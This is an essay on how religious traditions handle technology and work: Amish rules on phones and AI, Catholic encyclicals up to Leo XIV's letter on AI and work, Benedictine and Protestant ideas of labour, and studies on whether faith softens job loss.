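The Amish belong to the Anabaptist tradition, whose churches baptise only people old enough to choose it. The Amish have no national church authority. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) counts 3,285 church districts in North America, most with 20 to 40 households. Each district has its own *Ordnung*, a set of mostly unwritten rules about matters such as clothing, schooling and technology.

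Nolt, in *You hold the whole world in your hand*, explains how Amish rules change. Members review them twice a year, before communion. Only men can be ministers, but every baptised man and woman has an equal vote. The bishop can't decide for the church, though he controls the agenda and can delay a change or ignore one that is already under way. A few people often start using a device before the church has ruled on it. Their neighbours watch for months or years, talk it over and look at what nearby districts are doing. The church may then accept the device or tell its owners to give it up.

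Amish communities mainly consider what a device would do to families, neighbours and the church. Amish America's *Do Amish use technology?* reports that they worry about inventions that remove the need to rely on others in the community. The Amish based rules on this argument from mutual need long before anyone tested it on ChatGPT users. It also explains why many Amish people will hire a driver but not own a car. A passenger has to ask someone for the ride and plan the trip, while a car's owner can leave at any time.

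The rules are strictest in schools, which may have little more than a clock, a stove and a hand pump. They are also strict in homes, where children grow up and the church holds its services. They are looser in workshops and looser still on distant building sites.

### Telephones, power lines and mobile phones

Some Amish families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, had telephones on shared lines in the early 1900s. Invention & Technology's *Shunning The Telephone* quotes one of the few written accounts of the quarrel that turned the church against them. Two women were gossiping on the phone about a third, who picked up her own receiver and heard them. The dispute reached the church, and around 1910 its leaders decided that members should not have telephones. Some refused to give theirs up. The church lost a fifth of its members in a split that year, although those who left said the main issue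 was how strictly to shun people whom the church had expelled.

The remaining members still sometimes needed to call a doctor or a supplier, so families put up shared telephone booths at the ends of their lanes. Business owners later moved telephones closer to their shops. Nolt found advertisements that listed a half hour in the early morning as the best time to call, when the owner would be standing by the phone.

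Most Amish groups refuse power from public lines because it makes adding new devices too easy. Once a house has sockets in every room, the family can plug in a television without asking anyone. These groups allow some batteries, bottled gas and solar panels, which they can match to a particular use. Carpenters run their tools on compressed air from a diesel engine. One minister joked that nobody has yet worked out how to run a television on compressed air, according to the website Peaceful Societies, at the University of North Carolina at Greensboro, in its account of research by Jameson Wetmore.

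Mobile phones were harder to judge. Amish builders began using them in the early 1990s on sites without telephone lines, and many people saw them as a version of the business telephone. Later phones came with cameras, text messaging and internet access. The usual anthropological account, in which a church evaluates a finished invention, does not fit mobile phones because they kept changing after people had accepted them.

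Ems's *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over* describes how one settlement dealt with mobile phones. About a hundred building crews left the settlement every day and needed to make calls, but ministers feared that private messages would encourage affairs and that smartphones would bring pornography. Someone connected an ordinary desk telephone to a box that used the mobile network and drew power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter. A crew shared this "black-box phone", which was awkward to carry and could not send texts, and everyone nearby could hear the conversation.

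Allen Hoover, a Mennonite, took a similar approach to computers. He built one for spreadsheets and invoices, with no internet connection, photographs or games. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he sells about 400 a year and that some communities banned it for being too much like an ordinary computer.

AI is now testing these rules. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* describes a 21-year-old in Holmes County, Ohio, whose church bans smartphones. When he needed to research an excavator for his employer, he called ChatGPT on his flip phone. A local expert estimates that fewer than half of the county's Amish people have internet access, and that fewer than a tenth of those who do have tried generative AI. Rules about screens and electricity do little to control a service that anyone can reach with a voice call. A church that wanted to control AI would have to discuss which questions people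 should ask each other instead of AI.

### Growth, work and well-being

Elizabethtown College estimates that the Amish population reached about 421,200 in June 2026, 32 per cent more than in 2017. The population doubles about every twenty years. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85 per cent of the children join the church as young adults, but very few outsiders join.

There is not enough affordable farmland for so many people. In the settlement around Holmes County, Charles Hurst and David McConnell found that fewer than a fifth of household heads were still farming by the mid-2000s. Others build houses, make furniture, run shops or work in factories. The Daily Herald's *New technology is making us more like the Amish* says that churches gradually allowed air-powered tools so that Amish workshops could compete. Without these tools, more members would have had to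 work for outside employers, away from other church members and their religious holidays.

The evidence on Amish well-being is favourable but limited. In 2004 the psychologists Ed Diener and Martin Seligman reported that a sample of Pennsylvania Amish had an average life satisfaction of 5.8 on a seven-point scale, the same as a group of the richest Americans. In 2007 Kirk Miller and colleagues compared 288 Amish women in Lancaster County with other women in the region. The Amish women reported less stress, fewer symptoms of depression and more support from others. Neither sample included people who had left the Amish, and a culture that values humility and acceptance may discourage complaint. The studies can't separate the effect of the technology rules from that of faith, large families or living near relatives.

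Amish communities keep a good deal of work that machines could do, partly so that children learn to work hard, so they are not evidence about life without work either. A teenager who helps rebuild a neighbour's barn gets all five of Jahoda's latent benefits in a day, without pay.

### What the rules cost

Amish children usually leave school at about 14, which the US Supreme Court allowed in 1972 in *Wisconsin v. Yoder*. The *Ordnung* of Old Order churches, the largest Amish branch, forbids high school and college. Their limited schooling restricts what people can do if they leave the community, so the high retention rate is only partly a sign of contentment. Someone who leaves after baptism may also face shunning, which Ems says can be devastating. She adds that the Amish enforce gender roles strictly.

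Among the Amish, even a small offence can have serious consequences. Eli Yoder told Richland Source, an Ohio news site, that church elders refused to baptise him because he had ridden a bicycle. He left at 18 and now drives a truck. Disagreements over technology can also divide whole communities. *Amish Workarounds* (Ems, 2014) recounts a dispute over kerosene refrigerators in northern Indiana in the 1980s. Most people wanted the refrigerators, and the community ousted one bishop who objected. A small group moved to Michigan to live without them.

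Enforcement is also incomplete. Ems met many people who owned a mobile phone although their church forbade it. She doesn't think this is hypocrisy, but a sign that there is room for personal judgement. But CSPO's *We’re becoming a bit more Amish* points out that it is hard to keep a rule when nobody can catch you breaking it, and a phone is easy to hide in a pocket.

The Amish also depend on people who don't share their rules. They hire outsiders' cars, use their hospitals, sell them goods from Amish workshops and learn from their mistakes with new inventions. When the recession of 2008 and 2009 closed motor home factories in northern Indiana, Amish workers lost their jobs along with their non-Amish coworkers. If automation took away their customers' incomes, the *Ordnung* could not protect Amish furniture makers from losing sales.

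### Why the Amish lasted and the Luddites did not

The Luddites needed to control what their employers and competitors did. One mill full of shearing frames could ruin croppers across the district, even if every other master kept to hand shears. An Amish church makes rules only for its own members. If a fifth of them leave to use telephones, the rest can carry on without telephones. Their neighbours' televisions also do little to disrupt an Amish family's evenings.

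The Amish have accepted more technology where they compete with outsiders, much as the small Yorkshire masters did. Their workshops have power tools, and their builders have phones. Michigan Public (2013) reported that they were adopting technology faster as more of them became entrepreneurs. They have kept the most control over technology in their homes and schools, which don't have to compete on price.

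Governments also treated the two groups differently. The British government sent an army against the Luddites, who threatened other people's property in wartime. The Amish are pacifists and threatened nobody, and American courts and legislatures exempted them from some schooling laws and from Social Security. Their small numbers helped, since a government might be less willing to let half the country keep its children out of high school.

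### Whether the method needs a shared faith

In *Approach Technology Like the Amish*, the writer Cal Newport recommends borrowing the Amish method without the religion. He suggests that people decide what they value and then judge each device by its effect on those values. One person can do this, but it leaves out the church's part in the decision. An Amish businessman quoted by Nolt told teenagers that individuals can't make consistently good choices alone, and that a private device hides their choices from everyone who might help. Ems also favours making decisions about AI and smartphones collectively, though she doubts that outsiders could copy the whole Amish model.

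Some secular groups have managed to control technology collectively in a narrow way. In an American scheme called Wait Until 8th, parents promise not to give a child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, and the promise takes effect once ten families in the child's school year have signed. This weakens the child's best argument, that everyone else has one. Parents make only one sacrifice, for a few years, and those who break the promise don't risk losing their family or their salvation. A shared purpose may be enough to sustain a rule like that, but probably not one that governs a whole way of life.

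Controlling machines at work is harder, because a secular group, like the Luddites, faces competitors who ignore its rules. Hollywood's screenwriters made some progress after a five-month strike in 2023. Their contract let writers use AI if the studio agreed, but studios could not require them to use it or treat its output as a writer's work. Like the stocking knitters, the writers mainly wanted to protect their pay and credit, and they accepted the machine if these were protected. Unlike the knitters, they had a union that covered nearly all the major studios and could legally strike. But the contract did not bind film-makers abroad or people who made videos with AI and put them online.

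## Catholic teaching on work, from 1891 to 2026

Popes try to persuade employers, unions and governments, mainly through encyclicals, which are long letters on Catholic teaching. The Catholic Church, which has about 1.4 billion members, has no rules about machines comparable to those the Amish make in each small church district. The early encyclicals on work dealt mostly with what employers owe their workers. Later ones focus more on what work does for the worker, so they treat unemployment as more than a loss of pay. Popes also have to explain how people who can't work can live well.

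### From the worker's wage to the worker

In *Rerum Novarum* (1891), Leo XIII wrote that industrial workers faced greedy employers "isolated and helpless", because governments had abolished the old guilds and nothing had replaced them. He rejected socialism and defended private property. But he supported workers' unions, wanted shorter hours for miners, and said a wage must be enough for a thrifty worker to live on, even if the worker had agreed to less.

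Leo XIII argues for a living wage on the grounds that labour is both personal, because a man's strength is his own, and necessary, because he has no other way to get what he needs to live. If labour were only personal, a worker would be free to accept a tiny wage or none. But because he must work to live, he is forced to accept a bad bargain, and that makes the bargain unjust. A secure guaranteed income would remove that necessity, so by this reasoning it would not be unjust for him to work without pay.

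Leo XIII thought people would have worked even if they had never needed to. In the biblical story, God makes labour painful as a punishment for Adam's disobedience. The pope wrote that if Adam had obeyed, work would have been his free choice and his delight.

Ninety years later, in *Laborem Exercens*, John Paul II (1981) distinguished two senses of work. The objective sense covers what people produce and the tools they use. The subjective sense covers the person doing the work and how it changes them. A potter and a machine may make identical bowls, but only the potter can become more skilful or patient by making one. John Paul II held that the subjective sense matters more. He wrote that work is "for man" and not man "for work", and that by working a person becomes "more a human being". He also pointed out that Jesus had spent most of his life as a carpenter. John Paul II had worked in a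 quarry and a chemical plant during the German occupation of Poland.

If John Paul II is right, a machine that makes better bowls does not affect the most important part of the potter's work, which would be some comfort to people facing an achievement gap. But people may not develop much through work if they know that nobody needs the result. The Welsh miners Jahoda studied, for example, did not regard surrogate work as real work. John Paul II also described work as activity directed at something outside the worker, so he probably would not have been satisfied with making bowls only to throw them away.

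In *Laborem Exercens* (1981), John Paul II wrote that technology is an ally of workers but can become almost an enemy when it takes away their jobs, or their satisfaction and responsibility in work. He held that unemployment is always an evil, and that society has a duty to pay benefits to the unemployed because God meant the earth's goods for everyone.

Two Vatican departments applied these ideas to AI in *Antiqua et Nova* (2025). They accepted that AI could create jobs and free people for more inventive tasks, but warned that it often makes workers keep pace with machines, puts them under surveillance and erodes their skills. Even if human labour lost its economic value, they wrote, human lives would still be valuable. They also repeated Pope Francis's view that replacing more and more human work would harm humanity. The two claims are compatible because people can lose something that is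 good for them without losing any of their worth.

### Magnifica Humanitas on work and aid

Pope Leo XIV, Francis's successor, chose his name partly because of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed his letter on AI on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*.

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) calls work "a requirement of the human condition" and a normal path to maturity and fulfilment. His reasons are that, by working, people use their abilities, support their families, learn to co-operate, build things that none of them could build alone, and continue God's work of creation. The last reason is a matter of faith, but the others resemble Jahoda's latent benefits and Kim and Scheller-Wolf's argument that people need an organisation to act through, so evidence can count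 for or against them.

He concludes that financial help for the poor may be necessary in emergencies but "cannot become the sole response", since the aim is for each person to live with dignity through their own work. This doesn't quite rule out a guaranteed income, because he objects to relying on cash alone, and elsewhere in the letter he asks for redistribution and new rights of access to essential goods. Francis had said much the same about aid in 2015, yet in 2020 he suggested it might be time to consider a universal basic wage for people such as street vendors and carers, whose work earns very little in the market. He evidently thought a regular payment could support work as well as replace it, and most recipients in the cash trials kept working.

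### Forced inactivity and citizenship

Leo XIV then considers a technically advanced society in which only a small fraction of people have jobs. The rest would face "forced inactivity", without responsibility or daily tasks, and he expects them to become poorer as human beings even as their society grows richer. This is close to what happened in Marienthal, but the villagers there also lacked money, and the pope's argument is meant to apply even to people who have enough.

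The word "forced" matters because people who retire willingly do better than those who are forced to. The pope's warning fits people who lose work they wanted to keep. He says little about those who would be glad to stop, and most workers in Jacobs's survey said they would leave their jobs if they kept their full pay.

Above all, he insists that governments and businesses give high priority to access to work for everyone. But where work declines because of changes outside democratic control, he wants societies to "rethink the nature of work and its connection to citizenship", so that unemployed people can still take part. This is the closest he comes to planning for a lasting shortage of jobs.

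He doesn't explain what should change. One possibility is to separate rights from employment. Many Americans get health insurance through an employer, for example, and a government could give it to every resident instead. Separating respect from employment would be harder, but people already respect retirees. A society with too few jobs might create a similar status for younger people, though other people would have to accept that they deserved it.

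### Families and the proposed measures

Leo XIV writes that employers who cut labour costs may gain in the short term, but that unemployment and insecurity wear away families and then society, "as if by a silent virus". The American study of industrial robots supports part of this. However, it found that divorce rose even though more people had jobs, so preserving jobs would not be enough to protect families if the jobs paid badly. The pope also asks for stable work of good quality. He defines the family as a lasting union between a man and a woman, so he would presumably count the rise in unmarried couples as a harm. The study does not.

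He worries most about the young. Quoting the American bishops, he says that work is where people form an identity, make friends, learn responsibility and discover their vocation. If AI does reduce entry-level hiring, as the American payroll records suggest, it would affect people when they are starting to do these things.

His proposals fall to different groups:

- Employers who introduce automation or AI should also take steps, which others can verify, to protect jobs, retrain workers and give them a say.
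- Companies should treat the quality of their jobs as one measure of their success.
- Governments should make training available to everyone, support businesses that create jobs, and favour stable employment that leaves time for family and rest.
- Schools and local networks should support young people through changes of direction, so that uncertainty doesn't lead to loneliness or addiction.

The first proposal is the most demanding. The pope welcomes machines that take over dangerous or repetitive tasks, but says that protecting jobs must remain the general rule and that higher profits can't justify systematically sacrificing jobs. A hospital could probably meet this standard if it replaced its typists with software and spent the savings on nurses, but a company that used the savings to raise its dividend could not.

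Such a company might also be able to undercut competitors that kept their staff, as happened in the stocking trade. Leo XIV recognises this difficulty. He says unions and co-operatives can no longer manage alone and calls for shared rules, including international ones. Retraining has a different weakness, since it helps only if there are jobs to train for.

### How Benedictines join work and prayer

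The pope credits Benedict of Nursia with the insight that daily work can be part of a person's response to God. Benedict wrote his *Rule* for monks in sixth-century Italy. In summer, his monks worked from early morning until about ten, read until noon, ate, rested, and worked again until evening. They gathered to pray seven times during the day and once at night. At the signal for prayer, they had to put down whatever they were doing, however urgent it seemed.

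St Benedict thought idleness was bad for the soul, so he gave even sick or weak monks a light task. He also ruled that a craftsman who grew proud of how much his skill earned the monastery must stop practising his craft. For Benedict, work fed the monks and trained them in humility, and they didn't need to be the best at it. If a machine did the work better, the monks would no longer need to work for food, but they would still have reason to work as training in humility.

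Monks have also tried living without much manual work. By the late eleventh century, those at Cluny in Burgundy spent most of their day singing services while servants and tenants did most of the manual work. Cluny flourished for generations, so a community can organise a full life around something other than useful work. The Cistercians broke away from this style of monastic life, which they thought had lost something essential. They went back to working in the fields, although they too left much of the heavy work to lay brothers.

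Few people would accept the conditions that make Benedictine life possible. A monk gives up marriage and private property, promises to obey an abbot and expects to stay in the same community until death. He also enters this life by choice, whereas people who lose their jobs to automation usually have no say in it.

### Pieper's defence of leisure

The German Catholic philosopher Josef Pieper thought modern people, Catholics included, had come to value work too highly. He published *Leisure, the Basis of Culture* in 1948, when Germans were rebuilding their ruined cities and had good reason to admire hard work. Pieper feared a world of "total work", in which people see themselves only as workers and consider time well spent only if it is useful.

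He took his starting point from Aristotle, who wrote that we work in order to have leisure, as we make war in order to have peace. The Greek word for business literally means a lack of leisure. For Aristotle, the best use of leisure was contemplation, the effort to understand what is true for its own sake. He distinguished leisure from amusement and thought play couldn't be the purpose of life, because people play in order to rest before more work. This puts him at odds with Suits's utopia of games. He believed that Sparta declined after winning its wars because its citizens had trained only for fighting and did not know how to live in peace.

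Aristotle's free citizens had leisure because slaves did the work. He remarked that masters would need no slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. Automation could therefore remove the worst objection to his ideal of leisure. Pieper already wanted leisure for everyone, including wage earners.

Pieper distinguished leisure from a break. A clerk takes a coffee break so that she can work better afterwards, and the break is part of her working day. Leisure may refresh her too, but that is not its purpose. It requires a receptive state of mind, like looking at a landscape without trying to get anything from it. Pieper thought it a mistake to measure an activity's worth by its difficulty, because people receive some of the best things in life without earning them. He cited Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian, for the view that virtue lies in the good rather than in the difficult. John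 Paul II also cited Aquinas, but suggested that work may be good for people partly because of the toil.

Pieper's last step was to base leisure on worship. In a religious festival, people set aside time and goods they could have put to practical use, because they believe the world is good and want to celebrate it. He thought that without worship, leisure would turn into boredom or idleness.

If Pieper is right, a solved world would threaten the basis of a good life much less than Leo XIV fears. No machine can worship or contemplate on someone's behalf, even if it can compose hymns. Pieper would also not have expected free time alone to make the men of Marienthal flourish, because they had spent their lives in a world organised around the mill. However, hunger is a simpler explanation for their listlessness.

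The link between leisure and worship is the weakest part of Pieper's argument. An atheist absorbed in a string quartet seems to have everything he meant by leisure. He could reply that she is celebrating the goodness of the world without attributing it to God, but then it is hard to see what would count as leisure without worship, which makes the claim impossible to test.

The popes accept some of Pieper's argument. Leo XIII wrote that life on earth is not people's final purpose, and that Sunday rest is for worship, not idleness. John Paul II wrote that people should imitate God in resting as well as in working. But Leo XIV's paragraphs on work and families mention leisure mainly as something families need in balance with work. Pieper would have asked what people should be free to do before asking how much work that requires.

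### People who can't work and work nobody needs

If work is a requirement of the human condition, it is unclear how this applies to a woman with a severe brain injury who will never hold a job. John Paul II wrote that it would be unworthy of humanity to admit only "fully functional" people to work, and he asked employers and governments to create suitable jobs for disabled people. Such jobs would help those who can do some work, but his hope that they would also keep disabled people from feeling dependent on society offers little to those who will always be dependent.

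Leo XIV gives a better answer early in his letter, before he discusses work. He says that people's worth comes from God and does not depend on their abilities or what they produce, and he calls the idea that everyone must earn their worth "particularly insidious". He then distinguishes four senses of dignity. The last column of the table shows how each applies to the loss of a job.

| Kind of dignity | What it means | Can losing a job reduce it? |
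|---|---|---|
| Moral | How well a person chooses and acts | Not by itself |
| Social | A person's living conditions and the respect others show | Yes |
| Existential | How a person sees their own worth and the value of life | Yes |
| Ontological | The worth every human being has simply by existing | No |

This resolves an apparent contradiction with his claim that work "enhances" our dignity. Work can't enhance a worth that everyone already has in full, so he must mean one of the other kinds of dignity. The injured woman still has all of her dignity in the most important sense, and other people can protect her social dignity by treating her well.

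It doesn't settle whether she can reach maturity without work. Calling work the "normal" path suggests there are others. The Catholic philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre described one in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), where he argued that everyone depends on others for much of their life, and that knowing how to receive care well is a virtue. Retired people are an easier case, because John Paul II counted a pension among workers' rights and so can't have thought that people must keep a job all their lives to live well.

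The usual Catholic reply to the prospect of a society with no useful labour left is that work includes far more than employment. John Paul II defined work as any human activity, manual or intellectual, that people can recognise as work, and he included bringing up children. By that definition, people would still have plenty of work to do if there were no jobs.

Counting more activities as work, as this reply does, weakens the case against a guaranteed income. John Paul II supported grants for mothers who devoted themselves entirely to their families. He thus approved of regular payments to people without jobs, because he regarded what they did as work. The same reasoning would cover a man who looks after his father, and perhaps the retired bricklayer who counts birds. Leo XIV seems to use the wide meaning of work when he describes people as continuing God's creation and the narrow one when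 he warns about unemployment. If he used the wide meaning throughout, mass unemployment would still be a serious problem, but people without jobs would not necessarily be inactive.

Unpaid work does not necessarily give people what they valued in a job. The women of Marienthal had plenty of housework and still wanted to return to the mill. They might have disagreed with Leo XIII, who thought women were naturally suited to work at home.

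In Bostrom's utopia, robots could take over even much of the housework and care. Leo XIII wrote that Adam, before the Fall, worked because he enjoyed it, not because he had to. People in Bostrom's utopia could garden or build for the same reason. But Leo XIII was describing a lost paradise, and he warned that anyone who promised workers a life free from pain and trouble was deceiving them.

### How people received the encyclical

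Catholic commentators mostly approved of the letter. In *A.I. and the human person*, the theologian Thomas Massaro (2026) found the pope's judgements about the technology measured. The political theologian Anna Rowlands said at the launch that the letter offered a new synthesis of the Church's social teaching, according to the Vatican's *Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed*. Famiglia Cristiana's *Leone XIV e l’intelligenza artificiale* (2026) describes a discussion among Italian labour lawyers, trade unionists, business people and economists, who read the letter as an appeal to govern AI rather than an attack on it.

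A columnist for The Dialog, a Catholic newspaper in Delaware, went further and called mass displacement of workers for profit a foundational attack on human dignity. By the pope's distinctions between kinds of dignity, this claim is true of social dignity but can't be true of the kind that nobody can lose.

Daron Acemoglu welcomed the letter in *The Pope Should Have Gone Further on AI*, published in Social Europe, but thought the pope should have challenged the industry's aim of building machines that imitate people. Acemoglu wants companies to design AI that helps electricians, nurses and teachers do more. He doubts that governments would share the gains from automation fairly, because those of the last forty years went mostly to people at the top. The pope does ask for systems designed around people, so the disagreement is partly about how specific the letter should have been. Acemoglu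 also argued that AI had yet to show genuine creativity. That claim is hard to maintain after the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026, but his argument about who benefits doesn't depend on it.

People who follow AI closely were more inclined to think the pope had underestimated it. Olle Haggstrom, in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, hoped the Church would become a powerful ally against reckless AI companies, but thought the pope had seen only some of the risks. The newsletter Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) criticized him for never discussing artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost anything a person can), although the Vatican had done so a year earlier in *Antiqua et Nova*. The article also argued that retraining suits small-scale unemployment but would be useless against job losses on the scale AI companies are aiming for. This is a fair criticism of the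 retraining proposal but less fair to the letter as a whole, which also called for redistribution and a new link between work and citizenship, though in little detail.

Chris Olah (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was blunter at the encyclical's launch than the pope had been in the text. He said there was a real possibility that AI would displace human labour on a very large scale, and that supporting the people affected would then be "a moral imperative of historic proportions". His company is building the technology that might displace them, so he was also describing an obligation it might have. According to Aleteia's *What did Anthropic cofounder say at the encyclical presentation* (2026), he added that an AI lab can't answer what human flourishing looks like, and asked for the Church's help. Pieper's attempt to answer that question in 1948 had little to do with jobs.

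## The Protestant calling, and whether faith softens job loss

In his book on leisure, Pieper objected to a saying that the sociologist Max Weber had quoted, that people live for the sake of their work. The saying came from Count Zinzendorf, an eighteenth-century Protestant leader, who added that people with no more work to do suffer or fall asleep. Weber thought many Protestants had come to see work this way because they believed in a calling, the idea that God gives each person an ordinary occupation as a task. That belief might make unemployment harder to bear, but religion might also comfort people who lose their jobs. Researchers have found some evidence of both effects.

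### How ordinary work became a calling

In medieval Europe, having a calling usually meant being a monk, nun or priest. Martin Luther, a former monk, rejected this view in the 1520s. He taught that God saves people because of their faith, not their vows or good works, so a monk at prayer served God no better than a woman scrubbing a floor. In his German Bible he used the word *Beruf*, or calling, for everyday occupations. Such work mattered because it helped other people; as the Swedish theologian Gustaf Wingren summed up Luther's view, God doesn't need our good works, but our neighbour does.

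The Puritans, English Protestants who followed John Calvin, made the idea more demanding. William Perkins, a Cambridge preacher, taught around 1600 that everyone has a general calling to be a Christian and a particular calling to some useful occupation. He thought beggars, monks and idle gentlemen neglected their particular calling. Richard Baxter wrote in the 1670s that the rich had as much duty to work as the poor, so by his standard a guaranteed income would not excuse anyone from working.

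In *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904–05), Weber argued that the Protestant idea of a calling had helped shape modern attitudes to business. Calvinists believed God had already decided whom to save, and that nobody could change the decision or be certain of it. Weber thought they worked hard and methodically to calm their fear of hell, and took success in a calling as a sign that they might be saved. They also disapproved of luxury, so they put their profits back into the business. Their descendants lost the fear but still felt a duty to work and make money. Weber wrote that the Puritans had wanted to work in a calling, but people in his own time were forced to.

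Many scholars object that capitalism came before the Reformation. Clark and Lelkes (2005), in *Deliver Us from Evil*, cite research showing that capitalist institutions existed by then. Catholic merchants in Florence, for example, were running international banks in the fourteenth century. Weber could answer that he was explaining an attitude to work, not the origin of banks. Van Hoorn and Maseland (2013), in *Does a Protestant work ethic exist?*, read him this way, and add that he never said being Protestant makes people rich. But the sociologist James Coleman pointed out that Weber hadn't shown how the attitudes of individual believers combined to produce an economic system.

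For people facing automation, whether the Protestant calling left them feeling that they ought to have a job matters more than whether it produced capitalism.

### The cleaner who loses her calling

Luther's teaching gives a cleaner the same standing before God as a bishop. But it could also hurt her if her employer replaces her with a machine. If she believes that she serves God by cleaning, she may feel that she has failed God as well as her family.

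Both effects appear in an article that Robert Lauer, a Missouri pastor with a degree in electrical engineering, wrote for the evangelical magazine Christianity Today in 1964. He worried that automation made work lonely and stressful, and mentioned a British union that had demanded "lonesome pay". In response, he wanted churches to teach Luther's idea of the calling again, so that workers would see their daily tasks as part of God's own work. But he also wrote that to destroy a man's work was to destroy part of the man. Lauer meant this as a defence of workers, but it is little comfort to someone who has already lost their job. He expected people to work less and wanted the Church to help them use their leisure creatively, though he didn't explain how.

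Comment, another Christian magazine, accepted the implication. If humans were made for work, its editors wrote, automation gives us good reason to panic.

Some religious writers now reject the idea that a person's worth depends on being useful. Carr (2026), in *AI and the expendability of humans*, argues that Americans make dignity, health care and a livelihood conditional on productivity, and that fear of AI has exposed this. Carr, a scholar of the Hebrew Bible writing for a Baptist news site, says much of the Bible sorts people by their usefulness or obedience, and he doesn't blame Luther or the Puritans. His example is the flood, which God sends after deciding that human beings are more trouble than they are worth. He thinks the Bible also offers ways to build a different kind of society.

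Luther's own teaching contains a less drastic reply. As Lauer mentioned, Luther held that Christians serve God in their "station of life" as well as in their work, and a person has several stations at once. In 1522 Luther wrote that when a father washes his baby's nappies, God and all the angels smile. On this view, the cleaner who loses her job still has callings as a parent, neighbour and citizen, and they rank no lower than her paid work did.

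This is a good answer to her feeling that she has failed God. It may do less to change what other people think of her, particularly if her congregation prays every week that she will find a job. It also relies on Luther's point that our neighbour needs our good works, which would be much less true in a solved world.

### Whether unemployment hurts Protestants more

Researchers have had trouble measuring the Protestant work ethic by asking people about it. Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart found that people in Protestant societies expressed a weaker work ethic than people in many other societies. Van Hoorn and Maseland suspected that such answers reflect what people think they should say. They instead measured how much less satisfied unemployed people were than full-time workers, reasoning that people who value work more suffer more without it.

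The data came from 149,462 people in 82 societies, all of whom belonged to a religion and had rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 10 in large international surveys. The comparison adjusted for income, health, education, age, sex and marriage, so it left out much of the harm from lost pay. Unemployment lowered satisfaction by 0.33 points among people of other religions and by a further 0.13 points among Protestants, about 40 per cent more.

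Where people lived made a bigger difference. In fifteen countries with a Protestant history, including Germany, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States, unemployment lowered satisfaction by about 0.62 points, against 0.29 elsewhere. The table combines both factors, using van Hoorn and Maseland's most detailed estimates. For comparison, divorced people in the same surveys were 0.38 points less satisfied than married people.

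| Where the person lives | Loss for Protestants | Loss for members of other religions |
|---|---|---|
| Historically Protestant society | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Other society | 0.17 | 0.30 |

A Catholic in Sweden therefore seems to suffer more from unemployment than a Protestant in Brazil. The differences between the two columns are much less certain than those between the rows, and in a simpler analysis that accounted for where people lived, their own religion made no difference. This fits Weber's claim that the religious duty to work had become a secular one that everyone in the society feels. It also means that an unemployed person can't escape the norm to work by leaving the church.

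The result has several weaknesses. The fifteen countries differ from the others in many ways besides religion. Van Hoorn and Maseland checked whether differences between welfare states could explain the gap and found they could not, but their classification of welfare states covered only about 13 per cent of the people in the sample. They also acknowledge that they did not test causation. People who already valued work may have been more likely to become Protestants. Weber attributed the work ethic mainly to Calvinists and similar groups, but Sweden, Norway and Finland were Lutheran. If the effect is as strong there, something broader than fear about salvation must be causing it.

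### Whether belief and churchgoing soften the blow

Van Hoorn and Maseland left out people with no religion, so their study doesn't compare unemployed Protestants with unemployed non-religious people. Clark and Lelkes made that comparison with surveys covering 21 European countries. Unemployment hurt religious people of any denomination less than it hurt non-religious people. The two studies are compatible, because a Protestant may suffer more than a Catholic from losing a job but still suffer less than a non-religious person.

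Clark and Lelkes found a different pattern for divorce. It hurt Protestants less than non-religious people but hurt Catholics more, presumably because the Catholic Church does not accept divorce. Religion may comfort people best when it doesn't condemn their misfortune. If so, a church that taught, as Baxter did, that idleness is a sin would give unemployed people little comfort.

Religious comfort may also affect how people respond to unemployment. In the same research, unemployed religious people were less likely to look actively for a job, and unemployment benefits were lower in more religious countries. Clark and Lelkes suggest that believers want less insurance from the state because they already have some from religion. The comparison between countries is weak evidence for this, since religious countries in Europe also tend to be poorer. But their suggestion resembles Thompson's worry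 that Methodism consoled the weavers when they might have been demanding help.

Following the same people over time gives better evidence. *Religious Attendance Buffers the Impact of Unemployment on Life Satisfaction* (Lechner and Leopold, 2015) tracked 5,446 Germans for up to three years after they became unemployed. The more often people attended services, the less their satisfaction fell. Only weekly attenders adapted to unemployment over time, whereas Oesch and Lipps found no adaptation among Germans in general. Someone who goes to church every Sunday still has a fixed point in the week and people who expect to see them, so attendance may replace some of Jahoda's latent benefits. But weekly churchgoers are a small minority in Germany, and they may have had closer families or steadier temperaments to begin with.

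Two other studies tried to deal with such differences. *Religion as an Unemployment Insurance and the Basis of Support* (2015) matched religious people in Latin America and the Caribbean with similar non-religious people, and took account of their personal traits and social ties. Among the unemployed, religious people were still happier than non-religious people. Baylor University's *Religious Affiliation Protects People’s Well-Being During Distressful Times, Study Finds* describes an analysis of a daily poll of 1,000 Americans from 2008 to 2017, which included much of the Great Recession. Active Christians coped better with both booms and busts. However, most people keep their jobs in a recession, so this is evidence about hard times in general more than about unemployment.

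None of this makes faith a substitute for a job. In *Recession, Religion, and Happiness, 2006-2010*, Hout and Hastings found that American churchgoers were still happier than others during those years. But when they followed individuals over time, losing a job or income explained changes in happiness far better than church attendance did.

### What happened when shops opened on Sundays

Researchers can't assign people to go to church for ten years, but a change in American law gave many churchgoers a reason to stop. Most states had "blue laws", which restricted business on Sundays. In 1961 the Supreme Court set out a test for whether such laws were constitutional, and many failed because their lists of forbidden activities made no sense. One law allowed shops to sell radios but not televisions. As states repealed these laws, people could work or shop when they might have been in church.

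Giles, Hungerman and Oostrom (2023), in *Deaths of Despair and the Decline of American Religion*, used the repeals to test whether falling religious attendance contributed to deaths from suicide, drugs and alcohol. They compared states that repealed a broad, statewide law with states that did not repeal one at the same time. Their data covered 24 states between 1969 and 2000. Minnesota, South Carolina and Texas repealed their laws in 1985.

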